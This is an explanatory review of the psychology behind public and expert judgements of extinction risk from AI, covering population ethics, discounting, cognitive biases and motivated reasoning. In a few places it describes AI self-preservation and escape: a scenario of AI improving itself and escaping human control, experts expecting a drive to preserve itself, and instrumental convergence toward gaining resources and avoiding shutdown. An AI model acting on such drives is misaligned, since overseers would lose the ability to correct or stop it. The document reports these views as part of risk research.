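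Most people who find the view attractive also believe that it would be bad to create someone whose life is full of suffering. Together, the two beliefs imply that future suffering counts against humanity's survival, while future happiness doesn't count in its favor. Some philosophers have argued that anyone who holds both beliefs should welcome extinction, since some future people will almost certainly have terrible lives, but others dispute that this follows.

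Most of the people who disagreed with Parfit probably don't hold a person-affecting view. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 Americans to imagine adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. On a scale where 4 meant "equally good" and 7 "much better", the average answer was 5.1, while adding an extremely unhappy person averaged 3.1. People even saw adding someone with an exactly neutral life as a slight improvement (4.2).

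These answers are hard to reconcile with the belief that new happy lives have no value. But a person can think that an extra happy life makes the world slightly better and still think that killing someone is far worse. When Schubert and colleagues asked more abstractly whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the answers were also less positive, averaging 4.5, close to neutral.

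Caviola and colleagues also found that people want more happiness than suffering before they call a population worthwhile. Even when told that the happiness and suffering were equally intense, participants said on average that about 62% of people would have to be happy. Someone who holds that standard and expects the future to resemble the present could easily doubt that humanity's future has the huge positive value that Parfit's argument depends on.

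Other reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on the happiness of future people. Some philosophers hold that humanity is valuable in itself, so its end would be a loss beyond any effect on anyone's welfare. Ordinary people seem to find such reasons persuasive. Coleman and colleagues gave American participants a list of reasons why extinction would be bad. The loss of all human progress was among the three they endorsed most strongly, along with a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die.

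In *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against valuing humanity in itself, in addition to the welfare of future people, because the two values will sometimes conflict. If humanity could survive only with nearly everyone miserable, its value in itself would be a reason to carry on, but its members' welfare would be a reason to stop. Fanciullo contends that no plausible rule settles such conflicts, and that it is better to base the case for preventing extinction on future welfare alone, even though the other view is more appealing at first. A defender of that view could answer that values conflict everywhere in ethics and people manage without a rule.

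This dispute matters for the psychology because writers often say that people "undervalue" extinction, which implies that the public's estimate falls below a correct value. Surveys cannot settle whether it does. Most of Schubert's participants made an enormous error if future happy lives count as much as present ones, but if nobody is harmed by never being born, they were right and the people devoted to reducing existential risk were wrong.

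Without taking a side in the ethics, psychologists can test whether people make a mistake by their own standards, such as leaving out a fact they would consider important if they thought of it. The effect of the reminder suggests that some people make this mistake. The reminder changed answers by 20 to 27 percentage points, so at most that share of participants did, and fewer if some of them were only following the prompt.

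### What this could explain about reactions to AI

Parfit's question is about how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is, so the answers can't explain why someone thinks AI will never kill everyone. Two people could both say the first 80% of deaths makes the greater difference, while one puts the chance of extinction from AI at 50% and the other at zero.

How people answer this question could explain why those who accept the risk from AI don't rank it above other disasters. For example, a pandemic might have a 10% chance of killing 80% of humanity, and an AI system a 3% chance of killing everyone. If only deaths count, the pandemic is the bigger problem, with 640 million expected deaths against 240 million. If the loss of the future matters most, the AI system is, as long as survivors of the pandemic would probably recover. People who worry about AI because it might leave no survivors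 rely on the judgment that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe with survivors, which most of the public doesn't share.

Even if people don't see extinction as far worse than a catastrophe with survivors, that is a poor explanation for why they rank it below everyday problems. In one of Coleman and colleagues' studies, Americans ranked reducing extinction risk sixth of eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Someone who counts only deaths still has a strong reason to care about a small chance of losing everyone, so such low rankings must have another cause.

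Schubert's participants, by contrast, leaned towards funding the prevention of extinction ahead of health care and education. They compared only extinction prevention with a general description of other spending, whereas Coleman's participants ranked eight named issues. This difference in method is a good reason not to treat either result as a settled preference.

Even people who want to avoid extinction can choose poorly between ways of avoiding it. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) describes experiments in which participants played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three threats, any of which could end humanity. The experiments had 2,072 participants in total. Humanity has to survive every threat, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. Suppose the chance is 4% for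 one threat and 40% for another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% looks far more impressive but gives only 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%.

Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. This is an arithmetic mistake, unrelated to how much they value the future, and it matters little when the risks are small. If humanity has a 95% chance of surviving AI and a 99% chance of surviving a pandemic, adding one percentage point to the first makes the chance of surviving both 95.04%, while adding it to the second makes it 95%. The mistake would make a large difference only if the chance of surviving AI were very low, and few members of the public believe that.

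### Could believing the warning make people less patient?

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe another way people could accept the risk and still do little about it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, they argue that the more likely extinction seems, the less reason people have to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction.

The argument starts from discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. One reason to discount is that you might die before the benefit arrives. In Growiec and Prettner's model, each year a person faces a chance *m* of dying and humanity faces a chance *M* of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's benefits by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) and doesn't care which of the two risks might kill them.

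Now suppose that people care about their descendants as much as themselves. If the population stays constant, a new person replaces everyone who dies, so individual deaths no longer reduce the value of the future. Extinction still does, because it kills the descendants too. The yearly multiplier becomes 1 − *M*. Take a project that will pay out 100 in 50 years' time:

Extinction risk of 0.1% a year: 100 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95
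Extinction risk of 2% a year: 100 × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36

A project that costs 50 today is worth paying for if someone believes the lower figure, but not if they believe the higher one. Their choice depends on the risk they believe in, whatever the true risk is. Convincing the public that AI is dangerous could therefore make people less willing to pay for anything with a distant reward.

The logic is sound for a pension or a new railway, whose benefits depend on humanity surviving but don't help it to survive. Work that prevents extinction is different because it changes *M*. Growiec and Prettner therefore make an exception for cases where people believe that a measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI, would lower the risk. This exception covers much of what campaigners propose, so the paradox applies mainly to people who doubt that the proposals would work, and they already have a good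 reason not to pay for them.

The model also assumes that the yearly risk never changes, so a year of safety is worth the same however high the risk is. With a constant yearly risk of *M*, humanity can expect to last about 1/*M* years. At 2% that is 50 years, so removing the risk for one year gains 2% of 50 years, or one year. At 10% it is 10 years, and the gain is 10% of 10 years, which is also one year.

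But if AI is dangerous only until somebody learns to control it, and the risk then falls to 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to survive about 1,000 years after the dangerous period. Removing a 2% risk in the dangerous year would add 20 years to that expectation, and removing a 10% risk would add 100. In this case, the incentive to prevent extinction rises with the danger.

For most people, the risk of extinction would have only a tiny effect on patience. The median American estimate in Coleman and colleagues' studies, a 5% chance of extinction this century, is about 0.07% a year. Growiec and Prettner note that economic models usually assume people discount the future by around 5% a year, and that experiments with individuals give an average of about 33%. Adding 0.07 percentage points to either figure would hardly change anyone's decisions. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction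 within a decade would add about one percentage point, enough to affect a long-term investment but still small compared with ordinary impatience.

Growiec and Prettner present a theory and no data, so whether people behave this way is an open question. In the closest evidence from research on death, the delay-discounting experiment, people became more patient after thinking about their own deaths, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. That study was small, and it reminded people of a risk they already knew about, whereas the model is about people who come to believe the risk is higher. An experimenter could test the model by giving some participants a high expert estimate of extinction risk and others a low one, then offering both groups a choice between money now and more money later.

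## How do people judge the chance of something that has never happened?

People can agree that extinction would be terrible and still ignore a warning about it because the chance seems tiny. They could check that impression against past events for most dangers, but not for AI. Without such a record, even specialists disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 to 100 experts on various threats and about 100 superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the results in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Both groups gave about 0.004% for natural causes such as asteroid impacts, which scientists can estimate from the distant past. For AI, the AI experts gave 3% and the superforecasters gave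 0.38%, about one-eighth as much.

Humanity's long survival is not enough to judge the risk from advanced AI, because advanced AI did not exist for nearly all of that time. People therefore use mental shortcuts, and several biases on Yudkowsky's list and later lists describe how those shortcuts could mislead them.

Some of these errors are about how likely extinction is, and others are about how much harm it would do. Misjudging the harm can lead people to give the risk too little attention, but only an error about probability can make them disbelieve the warning.

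### What comes easily to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named it, tested it in 1973 by playing people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

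Another experiment from the same paper has held up less well. Most participants thought that letters such as K were more common as the first letter of English words than as the third, supposedly because people find it easier to search their memory by first letter. But Tversky and Kahneman had picked five consonants that are more common as the third letter, unlike most consonants. When Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in German in 1998, people's estimates did not fit the availability explanation.

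Nobody can remember a human extinction, so availability should make extinction seem unlikely whatever the cause. It can explain why people might doubt AI in particular only if other causes come to mind more easily. Elsey and Moss's British survey offers some evidence that they do, since people named asteroids and other cosmic events almost three times as often as AI. Children learn at school what an asteroid did to the dinosaurs, but they learn no comparable example for AI. Yet even the superforecasters, the less worried group in the tournament, thought AI nearly 100 times more likely to cause extinction than all natural causes together. The survey didn't measure how easily each cause came to mind, though, and some people may have considered AI but left it out because they found it unconvincing.

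The same heuristic can also make AI seem more dangerous. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to interest the public in AI risk, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues expect the heuristic to make people overestimate how often chatbots contribute to suicides, because one teenager's death received so much coverage. A famous accident involving an AI system could do the same for more serious dangers.

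### Why large numbers have little effect

The best-known example of scope insensitivity is the experiment on drowning birds that Yudkowsky cited. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. People who read that 2,000 birds died each year offered $80 on average, those who read 20,000 offered $78, and those who read 200,000 offered $88.

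However, the survey also described these deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone who noticed the percentages had some reason to give similar answers. The economist Richard Carson reviewed tests of this kind in 1997 and found that in most of them people offered more for larger benefits. The amounts usually rise much more slowly than the size of the benefit, but they rarely stay the same.

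Paul Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, calls the weak response to large numbers of deaths "psychic numbing". In a 1997 paper, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Participants apparently required more lives saved when more people were in danger because they were thinking about the proportion saved.

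Writers on extinction often cite this research to explain public indifference, but it could just as well predict concern. Extinction would kill everyone, so a measure that prevents it saves the largest possible proportion of people. Someone who judges by proportions should find such a measure especially worthwhile.

A related claim is that people care more about one named victim than about statistics. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, participants donated an average of $2.38 after reading about a hungry girl called Rokia and $1.14 after reading figures about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with 1,004 people and found no such difference.

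No published experiment seems to have tested whether people's concern changes with the number of deaths in a warning about AI. Even if concern stayed the same, that would explain only why people give the risk low priority. Neglecting long-term consequences, as participants did in Schubert and colleagues' experiments, is also an error about how bad extinction would be, if it is an error at all.

### Growth that starts slowly

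Some people may doubt that AI could become dangerous because they underestimate how quickly it is improving. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every nine months. After three years, it will have doubled four times and reached 16. Someone who sees it grow from 1 to 2 in the first nine months, and assumes it will keep adding 1 every nine months, will expect 5. After six years, the quantity will be 256, and the straight-line forecast will be 9.

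Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated this exponential growth bias in 1975. They showed people a series of numbers such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, described as a pollution index in successive years, and asked them to predict a later value. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth (Teichman and Zamir, 2022). Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that the error was much smaller when the series went down instead of up.

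Later tests have also found the bias, although its size depends heavily on the wording. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked 227 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary epidemic with 974 cases. None was taking a subject such as mathematics or physics. Half read how fast the cases grew each day, and the others read how long they took to double. Everyone then estimated, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days.

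| How the question described growth | Correct answer | Median estimate | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |

When growth was fairly slow and the question gave a doubling time, the median estimate was slightly too high. Researchers often describe AI progress in doubling times, the format that produces the smallest error. But people can know about the bias and still show it. Most of the students guessed too low on the fast-growth question. When the researchers asked at the end of the study how other participants had answered it, 83% of one group and 91% of the other said most had guessed too low. The students also greatly underestimated how many infections a lower growth rate would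 prevent. If people make the same mistake about AI, they will undervalue proposals to slow it down.

The bias can also affect which policies people support. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Participants remembered almost steady growth, with too many cases at the start and too few at the end, and underestimated the overall increase by 46%. In a second study, a three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days made estimates more accurate and increased support for social distancing. In a third, people who predicted the number of cases in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than people who predicted only the final number, and were also more supportive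 of restrictions. Both increases in support were statistically significant but not by much (p = .019 and p = .024), so they need replication.

Several writers apply the bias to AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be "another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function", and cites a trend in which AI capabilities double every seven months. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the bias makes scenarios of rapid self-improvement seem unrealistic and therefore easy to dismiss. Neither paper tests whether people who are worse at judging exponential growth are also less worried about AI, though such a study would be easy to run.

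The polls also don't fit this explanation well. Someone who extends a trend in a straight line still expects plenty of improvement, but most people in YouGov's spring survey expected almost none over the next ten years. They must have another reason for their forecast, such as doubting that the recent trend will continue.

They could be right to doubt it. An epidemic slows down when it runs out of people to infect, and many other trends that look exponential at first level off in an S-shape. The questions in the experiments have a correct answer because they fix the growth rate, but nobody can fix the growth rate of AI. If the quantity in the example above stopped growing after two doublings, it would be 4 times its original size after three years, and the straight-line forecast of 5 would be much closer than the exponential forecast of 16.

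Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that this slowdown had already begun. They fitted an S-curve to the data that METR, an AI evaluation group, used for a well-known estimate of exponential progress, and found that the fastest growth was already in the past. AI has continued to improve rapidly since they published this in February, so their date for the turning point looks doubtful. They argue more broadly that the same data can support very different forecasts, and they don't offer one of their own.

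Some people make the opposite mistake of treating exponential growth as a law of nature. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, for sometimes writing as though such growth were simply a property of technology. Someone who extends every rapid trend indefinitely will expect powerful AI too soon. But underestimates have been more common in recent years. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in both 2021 and 2023, and experts underestimated it by even more.

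### Bad things happen to other people

In 1980 Neil Weinstein reported that American students, on average, thought their chances of misfortunes such as divorce and heart attacks were about 20% lower than their classmates', and their chances of good things such as a well-paid job about 15% higher. They couldn't all be luckier than average, so Weinstein called this unrealistic optimism.

Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in 2011 that the method itself could produce some of this apparent optimism. Suppose that 5 out of 100 students will get a disease, and that each student knows whether they will get it. They rate their own chance on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), so 95 students answer −3 and five answer +3. The average is −2.7, which makes the group look very optimistic even though every answer is right. Most of the misfortunes in such studies are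 rare, so the problem affects many of the results.

Unrealistic optimism in Weinstein's sense can't explain why people doubt extinction, because it involves comparing one's own chances with other people's, and extinction would kill everyone. It could still affect the people who build AI, since engineers at one company may believe that a rival's system is likely to go wrong and theirs isn't. The public could also be too hopeful about humanity as a whole, but Weinstein's experiment didn't measure that.

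Optimists don't always give low estimates. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI. Asked whether that meant the chance was zero, she said it was maybe 15%.

### Things that seem far away

Psychological distance is how remote something feels, whether because it lies in the future, happens elsewhere, affects strangers or seems unlikely. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think about remote things more abstractly. In one of their 1998 experiments, people described activities they would do either soon or in a year. Someone who will read a book tomorrow might describe it as turning pages, whereas someone who will read it next year might describe it as broadening their mind. People may be less frightened by a disaster they think about abstractly.

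A 2015 meta-analysis by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues, covering 267 experiments, found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstract thinking. But in 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues adjusted these results for publication bias and concluded that the size of the effect and the evidence for it had been greatly overestimated. Research on terror management theory had the same problem.

Extinction from AI seems remote to many people. In YouGov's survey, far more people expected AI to have a large effect on society than on their own lives. Bengio also says he took the danger seriously only once he thought about his children and grandchild. Neither shows that a sense of distance caused anyone to dismiss the risk. A person who thinks extinction unlikely has good reason to feel that it is remote, so the dismissal could instead cause the sense of distance.

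Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar argument using the "self-reference effect". They say people struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own experience, and point out that nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But in the 1977 experiment they cite, which tested memory, participants remembered adjectives better after deciding whether the words described them. This may help explain why people forget a warning about AI, but it doesn't show that they find the warning less believable.

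### Errors that make extinction seem more likely

Adding details to a story can make it seem more probable, even though each detail is one more thing that could be false. This is the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about events that might happen the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Their average was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, although the second event can't happen without the first.

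Many researchers have reproduced the fallacy, but fewer people commit it when they are asked about frequencies. In Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In 1988 Klaus Fiedler asked instead how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description, and the share who made the error fell from about nine in ten to about two in ten.

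Arguments that AI could cause human extinction often involve a chain of events. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step plausible may feel that the chance of the whole scenario is closer to 80%.

People can also make the opposite error and underestimate a risk, because things can go wrong in several ways and people tend to overlook those that nobody spells out. If five independent routes to disaster each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one will happen is 23%. In a 1994 paper by Tversky and Derek Koehler, participants estimated that 58% of deaths were due to natural causes. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so in this case the extra detail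 made people more accurate.

Films could have a similar effect by giving people a vivid picture of machines turning on humans. If availability works as Tversky and Kahneman thought, anyone who has seen *The Terminator* should find an AI takeover easier to imagine and therefore more likely. But fiction can also make the idea seem ridiculous. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that killer robots and heroic rescues lead audiences to put a takeover in the same category as supervillains. The little direct evidence there is doesn't suggest that films frighten people. When S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues surveyed 379 older Americans in 2016, those who could remember more robots from films were less anxious about robots. This is only a correlation, and people who like robots may watch more films about them.

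New technologies can also frighten people more than their record justifies. In research by Slovic and colleagues from the late 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic found that people's ratings depended largely on dread, which covers uncontrollable and catastrophic outcomes, and on how new and poorly understood a hazard seemed. Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated one of the original studies in 2016 and found much the same pattern.

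AI scores high on both counts, so people may overestimate its dangers. But the experts in Slovic's research judged risk mostly by deaths per year, while the public also considered how bad an accident could be. The argument about extinction is entirely about the worst case, and past deaths are no guide to that. Unfamiliarity is also a poor explanation for current worries, since in the older YouGov poll, frequent users of AI tools were more concerned about extinction than people who never used them.

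### Very small probabilities

People give small probabilities too much weight when they make choices. In an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, 72% of participants preferred a one in a thousand chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to receiving 5 pounds for certain. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain. In each choice, the two options are worth the same on average, so most people were treating one in a thousand as if it were more. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 paper's experiments in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced nearly all of the results, though often with smaller effects.

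The participants knew the exact probabilities, so their error was in how they acted on them. If people treat extinction the same way, they will worry about a one-in-a-thousand chance more than it warrants.

People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read a description of a risk, and too little when they learn about it from experience. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learned the odds by trying out gambles acted as if rare outcomes were less likely than they really were, partly because they often hadn't seen one. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who pays attention for 30 years has a 74% chance of never seeing it. The public's experience of AI comes mostly from using chatbots without disaster, while a person who reads an expert's estimate learns about the risk from a description. So one person might underestimate the same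 danger that another overestimates.

In another part of its project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%, and for extinction from any cause it was 5%. When the researchers then showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities and asked again, the medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for all causes.

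The estimated chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Multiplied by the world's population, that is a drop from about 160 million expected deaths to about 270. The researchers hadn't presented any new arguments about AI, so those can't explain the change.

According to Karger, most people can't tell very small probabilities apart, so they use 2% to mean "very unlikely" and give a much lower number once they see examples of very unlikely events. But people may also have taken the examples as a hint about the right answer. When the researchers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several participants chose the lowest number left. They may have wanted to say that the risk was as small as possible, whatever the number.

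The second question also asked for odds instead of percentages. In a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one commenter suggested that this change alone could have caused much of the drop, because people usually see percentages for everyday events and odds for things like lotteries. Another proposed testing the two explanations separately by pairing percentages with rare events and odds with common ones. Some readers also misread odds, thinking 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023).

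Reference points can make people more accurate when there is a known answer. In the podcast, Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about one in 50,000. Nobody can check in the same way whether 2% or one in 30 million is the better estimate for AI.

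### Why a list of biases can't settle the direction

The biases push in different directions, and nobody knows how strongly each one affects beliefs about AI, so we can't tell from a list of them whether people's estimates are too high or too low. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 4%. If growth bias cuts a person's estimate in half and vivid stories triple it, the estimate will be 6%, which is too high. If growth bias instead cuts the estimate to a quarter and vivid stories still triple it, the estimate will be 3%, which is too low.

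A single document can trigger opposing biases. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes step by step how AI could improve itself and escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect people to dismiss it because they don't grasp exponential growth. If readers commit the conjunction fallacy, however, its detail will make it more convincing than it should be. A writer who mentions only one of these biases can make readers look either complacent or gullible.

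To show that a group's estimates are too low, a researcher also needs a correct figure to compare them with. Schonger and Sele could calculate the number of infections, and Tversky and Kahneman could count the names on their lists. Researchers have no such figure for extinction, and *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a paper on how researchers estimate the chance of existential catastrophes, describes the existing estimates as speculative. The public's own estimate is also unclear, since the median has been 15%, 2% or one in 30 million depending on the survey.

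| Mechanism | Effect on how people see extinction from AI | General evidence | Direct evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Probability too low, or too high after vivid incidents | Good for some tasks, mixed for others | Only suggestive: Britons named asteroids more often |
| Scope insensitivity | Harm seems too small; no effect on belief | Good that concern grows too slowly, weak that it doesn't grow | No test found |
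| Exponential growth bias | Progress seems too slow, so probability too low | Strong, but smaller with doubling times | Often asserted; no test found |
| Unrealistic optimism | Probability too low, mainly among developers | Moderate; partly a statistical artefact | No test found |
| Psychological distance | Too little concern | Weak after correction for publication bias | Only suggestive: few expect a large effect on their own lives |
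| Conjunction fallacy | Probability of a detailed scenario too high | Strong, but smaller with frequencies | No test found |
| Vivid fiction | Probability too high, or too low if the idea seems silly | Weak | One survey linked remembering more film robots with less anxiety |
| Dread of new technology | Danger seems too great | Strong that dread affects ratings, unclear that this is an error | Weak: frequent users worry more |
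| Overweighting of small probabilities | Too much concern, or too little when people rely on experience | Strong | No test found |
| Trouble expressing small probabilities | Stated figures too high or too low | Moderate | Median fell from 2% to one in 30 million |

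## Do interests, identity or religious belief make people dismiss the risk?

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion because one wants it, by selectively searching for or weighing evidence. People can make other errors, such as underestimating exponential growth or overrating a tiny probability, without caring what the right answer is. But many people do care whether AI could kill everyone. An engineer who builds AI for a living would have to think about quitting if she came to believe it could, and someone whose friends all laugh at the idea would have to disagree with them.

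The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people's wishes influence their beliefs indirectly, by affecting which facts they recall and which studies they look for flaws in. To believe what they want, she argued, people still need reasons that seem good enough to convince an impartial observer. In an experiment she published in 1987, students read an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but among men, coffee drinking made no difference. If the women had differed because heavy coffee drinkers are better informed about caffeine, or harder to convince in general, the men should have shown the same pattern.

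### Loyalty to a group and dependence on a system

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studies a form of motivated reasoning that he calls identity-protective cognition. An ordinary person's opinion about AI has almost no effect on whether AI kills them, but it can greatly affect what their friends think of them. They may therefore be better off believing what their group believes, whatever the evidence. This applies equally to AI safety researchers, who could lose standing among their peers by deciding that the danger is small.

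Another variant is system justification, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji described in 1994. They proposed that people want to see the social and political arrangements they live under as fair and legitimate, even when those arrangements harm them. In studies Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay published in 2012, people who found an issue such as the economy too complicated felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more to manage the issue, and were less willing to learn about it. AI is at least as hard to understand as the economy, so some people may assume somebody competent has it under control. However, most Americans want independent safety standards for AI companies, which suggests that they don't trust the present system very much.

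### Motive or prior belief?

Kahan's best-known experiment shows how hard it is to prove that someone has a motive. He and his colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a small table of numbers and asked what it implied. Some saw numbers on whether a skin cream worked, and others on whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. In the handgun version, people read the table correctly more often when the right answer suited their politics, and the gap was widest among those best with numbers. But in 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample.

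People commonly judge the same information more favourably when it supports their political side. In 2019, Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that this bias was about equally strong in liberals and conservatives (*r* of roughly 0.25).

Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook objected in 2020 that most such experiments can't separate what people want from what they already believe. Suppose two people read a new study reporting that AI is dangerous. Both think that 80% of such studies are sound and always find the truth, while the other 20% are worthless and might as well toss a coin. If *p* is the chance a reader gave to AI being dangerous beforehand, the chance they should now give to the study being sound is:

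0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2 × 0.5)

A reader who started at 10% should give the study a 44% chance of being sound, and a reader who started at 90% should give it an 88% chance. They differ even though neither wanted a particular answer. Defenders of the motivational account can reply that the 10% might itself come from years of wishful thinking, but the reader's reaction to this one study doesn't show whether it does.

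Someone who started at exactly 50% should still give the study an 80% chance of being sound, because neither result would have been a surprise. The economist Michael Thaler tested this case in an experiment. Participants answered factual questions on politically charged subjects, such as crime, with a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true figure was higher, or lower, than theirs, and had to judge whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. The message gave no clue about its source, so a person without a motive should have trusted both kinds of message equally. Participants put more trust in the messages that suited their party.

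People therefore do engage in some motivated reasoning about politics, but the usual experiments probably exaggerate how much. Thaler's method won't work directly on questions about extinction, because nobody can check the answers. But a researcher could ask AI company employees to predict the result of a safety test, tell them the result was better or worse than they predicted, and see which message they trust more.

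The same problem affects the new political divide over AI. Liberals' concern about AI ending humanity rose sharply between 2023 and 2026, while conservatives' concern barely changed. People on each side may have adopted their group's view, but liberals may also have started with less trust in technology companies, or in the government that would have to regulate them. Politicians are less clearly divided. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that in September the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. If conservatives take their views on AI from Republican leaders, and more of those leaders come to agree with Cruz, conservatives' concern should rise.

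### What AI experts know and what they believe

People who build AI have the most obvious interest in thinking it is safe. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a "controllable tool" and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other group saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

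The clusters overlap considerably. Of all the experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

The survey allows a rough comparison between industry and universities. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

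| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

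Industry respondents were more dismissive than academics on the first two lines but not on the other three, and they were the group least likely to call safety work a waste of time. If a salary from an AI company made people dismiss the risk, industry respondents should have been more dismissive on all five lines.

None of these differences between industry and academia is reliable. Judging from the percentages and averages in the paper, only about 14 respondents worked in industry, compared with 57 academics and seven or eight safety researchers. For the first statement, the gap between industry and academia is 0.30 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 1.0. A survey this small could easily miss a real effect of self-interest. Academics are also an imperfect comparison group, since many hope for industry jobs or funding.

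Field's main explanation for scepticism is unfamiliarity. One of the concepts in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives the 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

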